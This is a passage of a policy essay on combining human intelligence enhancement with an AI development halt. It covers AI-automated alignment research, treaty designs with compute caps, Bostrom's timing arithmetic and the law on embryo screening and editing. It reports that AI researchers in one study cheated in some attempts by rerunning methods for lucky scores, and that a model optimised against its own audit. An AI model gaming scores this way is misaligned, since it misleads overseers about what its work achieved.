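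Carlsmith grants much of this. He admits that known answers are scarce in subjects like philosophy, that the experiments might show that even the best oversight methods are of limited use, and that any case for a system's safety has to combine different kinds of evidence, which is partly conceptual work. The remaining dispute is over how difficult it is to combine them. He thinks people could probably do it for the first trustworthy AI researcher. The example of the ten tests suggests more caution, because one misjudged assumption changed the answer a hundredfold even though every individual test was sound.

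*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* raises a different worry about speed. The most direct way to learn whether something works is to try it fully and see what happens, but in alignment this is often the least safe way. People trying to make AI more capable have many tasks on which they can safely do this. Carlsmith's plan could therefore work and still fall behind advances in capabilities, and he agrees that it needs restraint in building more capable AI.

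His proposal would be useful even if it failed, though. Experiments that plant known errors in research and count how many the reviewers find would reveal weak oversight before anyone relied on it. The hedge depends on people noticing when AI-assisted alignment fails, so people who fund enhancement have a reason to want these experiments too.

### One model, two kinds of research

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 used the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, for alignment-related research, with very different results.

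Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave it problems with scores attached. They picked ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreak" prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, and told teams of five AI researchers to train each one out of a small open model. Each method got about thirty minutes of training on one chip. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

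share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The AI researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement.

The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a test the AI researchers had never seen and, for the most part, in simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the reductions were partial. In two comparison runs on flattery, the AI researchers closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

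Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven problems that the humans attempted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was lopsided, since the humans got one attempt and no chance to revise it, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150. More surprisingly, AIs that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. A brilliant research director may have little to add on problems like these.

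But people had already done the conceptual work of deciding which ten behaviours mattered, choosing the tests and keeping one back. The choice of tests mattered a great deal, because improvement on a single test didn't carry over to others. The AI researchers also relied on the existing literature. For flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach. Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that AI researchers have no target when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it.

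The researchers caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. In a further trial, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave alignment training to an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% is probably inflated.

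*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on research tasks that had no score to optimise. The tasks came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble what it was built for. For each paper, the agent got the research question, six days and $3,000 of credit for running the model, plus extra computing power for experiments. One of each paper's original authors then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

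Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, giving the persona paper a two and the data paper a one on a scale of one to six. The engineering was excellent. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments almost unaided. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and nearly all of them thought the agents couldn't do this. The agents also started from hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five. The data agent tried a few signals, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

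The agents received good advice but made poor use of it. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and their built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a hint that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, which would help Carlsmith's plan. But they add that both papers were bad, so the AI reviewers might simply reject everything.

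Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions, so the problem isn't unique to Claude. The agents had only six days, while the human authors took months, but both agents ended with more than half of their model credit unspent, so a shortage of resources doesn't explain the result. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

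Neither question was conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, since experiments could have answered both, and this is awkward for his argument. The agents failed at judging how much evidence is enough and when to start again, and ordinary experimental research is full of such judgements. His plan begins with AI that does experimental alignment research at the level of top experts, and in mid-2026 these agents hadn't reached that level. But the failure was easy to see. Two people who knew the subject read the papers and said they were bad. At this stage, people seem more likely to notice AI's conceptual weakness than to miss it, although few alignment results will have a reviewer who has already spent months on the same question.

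Mathematics is one of the easiest fields in which to check AI's work. A program can check a formal proof line by line, so developers can train AI on proofs they know to be correct, and a false one does little harm. However good AI becomes at mathematics, its success is evidence about what training can do when checking is easy and reliable, but it gives little evidence about how well AI can choose what to prove, which machine checking leaves to people.

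### Would cleverer people judge better?

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that enhanced people are the remedy if AI stays weak at this kind of judgement, because it treats overconfidence as a lack of ability. On its account, no law of nature made the alchemists fool themselves. It holds that humans as a class just aren't "savvy, careful, and self-aware" enough to avoid doing so, and that people a step or two beyond Einstein might be.

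Isaac Newton, however, was one of the alchemists. He was as able as any scientist who has ever lived, and he spent decades on alchemy without finding out that it led nowhere. He made extraordinary progress in optics and mechanics, where he could check his ideas against the behavior of light and planets. This suggests that good feedback accounts for much of the success we credit to genius, though it doesn't refute MIRI, whose claim is about people more capable than Newton.

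MIRI's other example, Einstein's discovery of general relativity, is also less relevant than it looks. Carlsmith doesn't count relativity as conceptual research, because it made testable predictions. Einstein was remarkable for how little evidence he needed, but we know he was right because more evidence arrived later. We have mostly forgotten the equally confident theorists whose ideas were never confirmed. Needing less evidence would still be very valuable in alignment, where some experiments are too dangerous to run, but it is unclear whether it helps when there is nothing to observe at all.

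Direct evidence would come from a study that measured people's ability and then their judgement on questions whose answers came late or not at all. The indirect signs are mixed. *The cognitive decoupling elite*, a blog post, reports the view of Keith Stanovich, who studies rationality, that intelligence tests draw on an ability to set context aside and follow formal rules. The tests of cognitive bias on which intelligent people do better are the ones that also draw on this ability. Someone needs it to do the sum about the ten tests correctly, but it seems less useful for noticing that the ten tests share an assumption, which depends on knowing the context. Psychology offers similar evidence. It corrects its errors more slowly than physics, and nobody supposes that this is because psychologists are less intelligent.

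Some people think a trait other than raw intelligence is missing. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptocurrency and for his contributions to decision theory, describes his raw intelligence in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* as "smart but not world-class", at about 135 on the IQ scale. He looks to other traits to explain his achievements. Forethought interviewed him in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, and one question was whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* argues that scientists in a field without an agreed framework reason as philosophers do, by looking for assumptions that let them divide a subject into parts they can study separately. Conceptual alignment research fits that description well.

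One man's view of himself is weak evidence, and an IQ of 135 is still in the top 1%. But if philosophical judgement is even partly separate from IQ, it would be hard to select for. Embryo selection can only favour traits that researchers have measured in very large numbers of people, and no widely accepted test of philosophical judgement exists. A programme that selected for test scores would raise those scores but might improve judgement much less.

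More very able people could make up for some of this. Suppose one in a hundred of them has unusually good judgement, whatever their exact ability. If 300 people alive are clever enough for the hardest conceptual work, three of them also have the judgement. If strong enhancement raised the 300 to 10,000, a hundred would have it. Somebody would then have to identify those hundred in a field where it is hard to tell who is right.

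Another argument for relying on people has little to do with their intelligence. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that advanced AI will have to extend concepts such as honesty and harm to situations nobody has encountered, and should do so in ways people would endorse on reflection. There may be no correct answer apart from the one human reflection would reach. People have a natural advantage at this because they already reflect the way humans do. But unenhanced people have this advantage too, so it is more a reason to keep humans involved than to enhance them.

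As with distrust, the hedge helps only if AI's judgement is still poor when enhanced researchers are ready. Carlsmith points out that business strategy, product design and the search for cures all involve fuzzy judgement, so companies will spend a great deal of money training AI to be good at it. If AI's judgement stays poor despite this, the most likely reason is that nobody has found a reliable way to evaluate the work, and enhanced researchers would have to manage without one too. The hedge would then depend on their great ability making up for poor feedback.

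Researchers could partly test that bet now by planting subtle flaws in alignment papers, including faulty assumptions shared by several papers, and giving the papers to reviewers with similar training but different measured ability. If the most able reviewers found many more of the flaws, that would be the first direct support for enhancement as a remedy for this kind of failure. If they found no more than the others, advocates could still argue that people far beyond today's range would do better, but they would have no evidence for it.

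## What a halt on AI development would have to look like

Whether AI research assistants are untrustworthy or merely bad at conceptual work, enhanced researchers would arrive late, and somebody would have to hold back more capable AI until they had finished their work. MIRI sees no way to do that except a halt. *If Anyone Builds It* rules out enhancement "alongside AI development" because people well beyond Einstein's level would probably still fail to design a safe superintelligence in the middle of an arms race, even if medical AI of less than human ability sped up the biology.

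A long halt also needs something like enhancement to make the extra time useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that pausing made little sense when campaigners called for it in 2023, because nobody had a good use for the extra time. He says that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, but under a long halt they would still be studying the same ones decades later. Producing better researchers through enhancement is one way to use that time. MIRI doesn't ask supporters of a halt to favor enhancement, and it offers to work with people who want enhancement banned.

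A halt meant to support human intelligence enhancement would have to last for decades in every country able to build dangerous AI, and still leave biologists the computing they need.

### What each design would stop

MIRI's governance team has drafted a detailed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition. Its main rule would limit the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved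 list. People could keep using existing models but couldn't retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

To make this enforceable, governments would have 120 days to move AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient or brings superintelligence closer. Against violators, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt a project by other means. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades", for instance until alignment researchers have a record of solving such problems over many years.

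*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed an earlier treaty of this kind, a worldwide moratorium that drew on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

More than two dozen researchers proposed a different design in October 2026. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models well but are close to useless for training new ones. The pause would last about ten years. Because a few companies dominate the chip supply chain, governments would have few factories to watch.

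Amodei's proposals are much milder. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to have outside evaluators working inside the company confirm that it is. He says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. At the other extreme, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. But an American law wouldn't bind China, and a later Congress could repeal it.

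These designs treat AI for biology very differently. MIRI's draft lists medical technology among the activities that may get an exemption. The treaty's technical body could let such a project exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, although either the United States or China could veto the decision. MIRI has a reason to want this exemption because it thinks AI built for biotechnology might speed up human enhancement. The statistical scores that clinics use to select embryos need so little computing that the treaty wouldn't restrict them. General scientific assistants that read papers and plan experiments are the hard cases, because they would be very useful to a biologist but are also close to the general AI that the treaty is meant to prevent.

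The October design looks less convenient for biologists. A chip that can't efficiently train a chatbot probably can't train a large biological model either, so biologists would depend on older chips, which typically last only a few years. Amodei's plan would hardly hinder their work, because general models would keep improving, but it wouldn't allow the decades that enhanced children would need to grow up.

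### How a cap loses its force

Training methods improve, so a model of a given ability takes less computation to train every year. Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount has historically fallen by a factor of three per year. A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore permits increasingly capable models, even if everybody obeys it.

Suppose that on the day the halt begins, dangerous AI would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a thousand times the cap. The number is invented, since nobody knows the real one. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the cap stops protecting anyone after this many years:

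years of protection = log(1,000) / log(*g*)

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years of protection |
|---|---|
| 3 times (the historical rate) | 6 |
| 1.5 times | 17 |
| 1.2 times | 38 |
| 1.1 times | 72 |

At the historical rate, the cap would fail before an enhanced child could finish primary school. Making the initial margin a thousand times larger would add only six years. Slowing the research helps much more, so a halt long enough for enhancement depends mainly on the research ban.

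Even a good ban could fail suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. At the historical rate, that is about two years of progress. But if a ban had slowed efficiency gains to a factor of 1.2 a year, one such discovery would use up almost eleven years of protection at once, perhaps with no warning.

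The treaty's technical body could lower the caps as methods improved, and its director could lower them immediately for thirty days if there was a security risk. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree. If methods improved threefold each year, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. The limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, but they doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

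Better hardware would also weaken the halt, though less obviously. The treaty measures chips by their computing power, so a faster chip counts for more. But if the price of computing halved every three years, another invented rate, the $500,000 worth of chips would cost about $500 after thirty years. Governments could slow this down by restricting chip-making, and the draft treaty lets the coalition limit yearly production.

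One part of the draft is out of date. Scher and colleagues let existing models keep running because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Anthropic now estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. Even if governments stopped all training, people could still use today's models to look for better training methods, so inspectors would need to know what each model was working on. Scher and colleagues warned that this kind of monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited, and might become impossible. The October design has the same weakness because its chips are made to run existing models, though Holliday says their makers could restrict them to approved models.

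### How long such agreements last

Scher and colleagues find a precedent in arms control for nearly every clause. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the great powers to scrap warships, and under the START treaty, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile sites. These precedents are good evidence that rivals can accept strict limits and intrusive checks, but how they ended is less encouraging.

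Japan abandoned the interwar naval limits after fourteen years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles lasted from 1987 to 2019. If a halt on AI development lasted thirty years, a child conceived at the start would have roughly enough time to grow up and begin research, but little time to solve anything.

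The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent for a long halt. It took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived these four additional nuclear powers, and most people count the treaty as a success. MIRI thinks that a single superintelligence built by anyone could cause human extinction, so a halt on AI would have to work better than this treaty has.

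Bans on research have a worse record because research is easy to hide. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. Outsiders learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Scher and colleagues are encouraged that only thousands or tens of thousands of people, by their estimate, can advance frontier AI. They would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and check permitted training projects for unfamiliar methods. These measures would probably catch a company, but the Soviet case suggests that a determined government could hide a programme of the same size for more than a decade.

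The draft treaty would also keep the chips and the factories under supervision instead of destroying them. People could keep using AI, which helps the economy, but the halt would be less durable because a country that withdrew could start training almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the coalition dismantled both, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Keeping the chips is sensible if the halt lasts a few years, but destroying them looks much safer if it lasts thirty, because governments and alliances will change several times in that period. Destroying them would also take computing away from the biologists.

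The October design falls in between. As the old training chips wore out, the ability to train would shrink without anyone having to find every machine, but the factories would stay open and could go back to making the old chips. The pause would also last only ten years, so it would have to be renewed at least once before any child born during it became an adult.

### Where politics stands in late 2026

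As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government supports a halt. The most influential proposal, which Amodei made in September, aims to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his condition is that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime, and he wants tight controls on chip exports to prevent that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him. The blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

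Leaders at the United Nations called for the AI race to be slower and better coordinated. Aguirre (2026), writing in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, welcomed the call but wanted practical solutions. Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that recommends outside checks on AI companies but is voluntary. The United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

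In November, Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" to act. The same month, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called this substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in October.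 Amodei also wants a law requiring every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Thezvi's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that its example encourages others to race.

A child conceived on the first day of a two-year pause would be about fifteen months old when the pause ended. Even if every company fully adopted Amodei's plan, it would do nothing for the germline route and little for an adult method that doesn't exist yet. One country also couldn't provide enough time by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps two years.

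These small steps might still lead to limits on AI development. MIRI's draft includes a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building and adds limits as political support grows. Outside evaluators and a hotline would fit its first stage, whether or not the people who proposed them intended that. Opinion has also changed quickly. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their treaty didn't exist. A year later, the heads of the two leading laboratories were asking for a slower pace, partly because of one incident in which nobody was hurt.

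Amodei's opposition to a halt is conditional, too. He rejects one because he wants AI's benefits, fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and believes that AI can be built safely. If Anthropic stopped believing that safe development was possible, he writes, "we would stop". The hedge is meant for the case where AI can't be built safely and someone recognizes this. But one company stopping would fall far short of a treaty, and Amodei would still fear that authoritarian states would get ahead.

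### What a long wait costs people now alive

Even a halt that worked perfectly would have victims, since about 170,000 people die every day and a safe superintelligence might cure ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist.

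Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they might have 1,400, the figure if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it now lengthens the average life whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

Never building superintelligence is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of 9.4 years if the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and 3.9 years if it halves each year. The best wait is long enough for enhancement only if doom is almost certain and safety improves very slowly. With a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year, for example, it is 35.5 years. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something close to that, but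 few other people do. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before using it fully, and he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

Enhancement doesn't fit these tables well, because it would contribute almost nothing for decades and then perhaps a great deal. We can still use Bostrom's assumptions to estimate its value. Suppose the world waits thirty years and enhanced researchers then make superintelligence perfectly safe, which is a generous assumption. In Bostrom's model, one in forty people dies each year, so 47% of those alive today would survive the wait. Including the years lived during the wait, people alive today would live about 680 more years on average. Building superintelligence now would give them an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, where *x* is the risk of building it now, so waiting is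 better only if *x* is above 51%.

That threshold is too high, however, because the model has people dying too soon. Its rate of one in forty a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among the world's eight billion people, but the actual figure is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. An average of 40 remaining years may be right, but most people alive are fairly young, so relatively few of the deaths come in the first decades. At the real rate, allowing for an ageing population, about three quarters of the people alive today would survive a thirty-year wait. Waiting for safe superintelligence would then be better at any risk above roughly 25%. Many people who work on AI safety think the risk is at least that high, and many others don't.

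The best length of wait also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait returns to zero.

A more basic reply is that future generations also count. Bostrom leaves them to other work and says that his paper doesn't settle what would be best all things considered. He also cites his 2003 argument that, counting future people, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make human extinction less likely. Someone who gives much weight to future people can therefore accept all his arithmetic and still want a fifty-year halt.

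Surgery also differs from building superintelligence because a patient decides for herself, while a laboratory that accepted a 20% risk would accept it for billions of people, including many who would rather have an ordinary lifespan than take that risk. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments already spend heavily to prevent dangers hundreds of times less likely. Bostrom would answer that refusing to build superintelligence is also a decision on everyone's behalf, and that the old and the gravely ill have the most to lose from refusing.

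Medical progress during the halt would reduce that loss. If exempt AI and ordinary research extended lives by even ten or twenty years, many more people would live to see the halt end. The biological exemptions therefore matter to people who have no interest in enhancement, and might make a long halt easier to defend politically.

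## Whether biotechnology would stay legal and funded during a halt

A halt on AI would help human intelligence enhancement only if biologists were allowed to work on it during the halt, and under current law they mostly couldn't. The four powers that matter most are the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China. None of them allows anyone to make a baby from an edited embryo, and none has approved a way to make a healthy adult more intelligent. Embryo screening is the only method companies already sell, and it raises intelligence only slightly.

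### The law in late 2026, method by method

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening embryos for intelligence | Legal and on sale | Unlawful | National law; Germany and France allow testing only for serious disease | Medical testing only |
| Babies from edited embryos | Blocked, because the regulator may not review applications | Unlawful | No clinical trials; many national bans | A crime since 2021 |
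| Babies from eggs or sperm made from stem cells | No specific ban, no approved use | Unlawful | National law, no approved use | No approved use |
| Gene therapy in adult brains | For disease, with approval | For disease, with approval | For disease, with approval | For disease, with approval |
| Brain implants | For disease or disability, with approval | For disease or disability, with approval | For disease or disability, with approval | For disease or disability, with approval |

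No American federal law forbids screening embryos for intelligence. Nucleus Genomics scores the embryos a couple has made by IVF (in vitro fertilisation), and the parents choose one. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports the company's claim that choosing the top embryo of ten gains about 7 IQ points over an average one. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated about 3. Both figures fall far short of strong enhancement. The advertising industry's watchdog recommended in September that Nucleus stop implying it can pick out the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, thinks clinics should not use such screening yet. Hundreds of American clinics offer it in some form, according to Minfin's *Ребенок на заказ. Как генетический отбор становится новым бизнесом* (2026).

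British law bans every embryo test that it doesn't expressly permit. Peter Thompson, chief executive of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK* that polygenic screening (PGT-P), which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, has no permitted purpose. The NHS Genomics Education Programme warns that a clinic that offered it would risk its licence and possibly criminal charges. Femtech World reports that couples get round the ban by sending their embryos' data to American firms for ranking. Thompson says that a British doctor who acts on such a ranking breaks the law, and that patients have no automatic right to the raw data, though a British embryologist argues in PET's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* that they do. The ban is hard to enforce because patients needn't say why they prefer one embryo. Cristina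 Hickman, who founded a London clinic, doubts that a judge would order the transfer of a different one, according to PET's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*.

Heritable editing is much more tightly controlled. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review an experimental treatment of this kind before anyone may try it on patients. Since 2015, Congress has blocked that review with a rider, a condition attached to the yearly budget. According to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, the version in the House's 2027 bill bars the FDA from spending money even on receiving an application, and no application may take effect. The House narrowly passed the bill on 4 June (Heller, 2026, *House OKs Agriculture spending bill with 'modest' cuts*). Congress could end the rider by leaving it out of a single budget. A House subcommittee left it out in 2019,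 but the full committee put it back within weeks.

The rider doesn't stop anyone from editing embryos in a laboratory with private money. But health spending bills also restrict the use of federal money for embryo research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. American work on embryo editing therefore depends on investors and donors.

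Bans elsewhere don't need yearly renewal. British clinics may not transfer an embryo with altered nuclear DNA. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation prohibits gene therapy trials that change a participant's germline. A Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui for three years over the first edited babies, whose birth he announced in 2018. In 2021, China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. About 70 countries forbid pregnancies from edited embryos, according to Kauno diena's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*.

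Much of the biotechnology industry wants these bans to stay. In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a worldwide ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly treat patients who are already alive, and a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in them without bringing them any benefit. If the moratorium had started that month, a child edited as an embryo on the day it ended would turn eighteen in about 2054.

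A few companies are preparing for the law to change. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics (Truthdig, *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*). Origin tests gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos and hopes its data will persuade Congress to drop the rider (NPR, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from backers including OpenAI's Sam Altman (Origo, *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora*, 2026). Tie says she cares only about preventing disease, but Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR he thinks such companies' real aim is to improve babies.

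More accurate editing would weaken the case for bans that rest on safety alone. In June, researchers at Columbia University edited early embryos with unusual precision. But their study had not passed peer review, and the biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha told Scientific American that it doesn't establish "genome-wide safety or clinical readiness".

Eggs and sperm made from stem cells could give parents, or an enhancement programme, far more embryos to choose from. British law forbids their use in treatment, though the HFEA wants Parliament to regulate them in time. Its members favour a change that would let ministers permit their use later without reopening the whole fertility act, according to PET's *HFEA recommends law review in light of lab-made eggs and sperm*. American law has no such explicit ban. The rider covers embryos deliberately created with a heritable modification, so it would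 apply to a plan that combined lab-made eggs with editing, but perhaps not to one that only selected among the resulting embryos. The FDA would probably still require trials.

Enhancing adults faces no comparable ban, because changes to an adult's brain don't pass to children. In 2024, the FDA approved its first gene therapy that surgeons deliver directly into the brain, for a rare enzyme deficiency. Companies are testing brain implants in paralysed people, and the Chinese government has set 2027 as its target for breakthroughs in this technology. But regulators weigh risk against benefit, and a healthy volunteer has much less to gain from brain surgery than a paralysed one. Doctors in the United States could get round this obstacle by prescribing off-label, since they may use an approved treatment for other purposes. If a gene therapy for dementia also improved thinking in healthy people,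 some of them would find a doctor willing to provide it.

Doctors have less freedom to invent their own treatments. The FDA has won a permanent injunction against a group of Californian stem cell clinics (Foong, 2026, *At last*). Britain plans to bring some genome editing treatments under its legal definition of gene therapy medicines (Delange, 2026, *UK to update regulatory definition of gene therapy medicines*). That would give developers a recognised path to approval, at least for treating disease.

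### Why restrictions might spread from AI to biology

A government that had just halted AI would have accepted the principle that companies may not take irreversible risks with everyone's future, however large the promised benefits. Critics of heritable editing already make a similar argument, that an edit could harm the child and the child's descendants, none of whom agreed to it. A public that had refused to let Silicon Valley take such a risk with AI may see little reason to allow one with heritable editing.

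The two technologies also share some backers. Altman runs an AI company and has invested in embryo editing. Benson-Tilsen's Berkeley Genomics Project held its 2025 conference at a venue that serves as a base for the rationalists, a community very concerned about AI risk. According to Truthdig, several participants told the magazine Undark that a blogger known for race science attended. Opponents of enhancement could present the plan as a small group's scheme to stop other people's technology and promote its own. That accusation is easier to make because *If Anyone Builds It* asks policymakers for "innovation-positive" rules on enhancement while MIRI campaigns for the strictest possible rules on AI.

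People already fear that biotechnology will lead to eugenics and inequality, independently of the AI debate. Katie Hasson, who runs the watchdog group Center for Genetics and Society, told NPR that some investors' vision of mass-produced, engineered humans is "horrifying". In *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) says that selling parents a choice of embryo is already eugenics. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families are buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. A halt could increase concern about inequality, because if machines stopped getting smarter, human intelligence would keep its economic value and an inherited advantage in it would be worth more.

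Shared regulators are less likely than one might expect to extend an AI halt to biotechnology. Inspectors who count AI chips would have no reason to inspect fertility clinics, and the FDA has no authority over most AI research. In China, however, the same central leadership would decide both policies, and it has already made implanting gene-edited human embryos a crime.

### Why biology might escape

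MIRI's case for halting AI rests on the claim that one superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone, and nobody claims that about a gene-edited child. A mistake in editing could be terrible for a family, but doctors would have years to notice it and stop using the procedure. A politician can therefore support a halt on AI for reasons that don't apply to biology, and a treaty limited to AI would be easier to negotiate than one that also covered human reproduction.

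Demand from patients would also help protect biotechnology. NPR interviewed a woman from a family with an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer. She and her husband have invested in Origin and donated three affected embryos to its research. People like them make a sympathetic case for editing, and much of the research they want would also serve enhancement. Embryo selection doesn't need a new industry, because fertility clinics already exist and parents already pay for IVF. Medical demand protects the adult route even better, since almost nobody objects to repairing a damaged brain.

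Competition between states might also favour biotechnology, because countries that a treaty kept from competing in AI might see cleverer citizens as one of the few advantages left. The Adam Smith Institute's *The implications of designer babies* argues that intelligence benefits the neighbours of those who have it, and that a British ban would only restrict enhancement to people who can afford to go abroad for it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants the government to review fertility law now, partly to protect Britain's competitive position, though its concern is embryo models and lab-made eggs and sperm, not intelligence.

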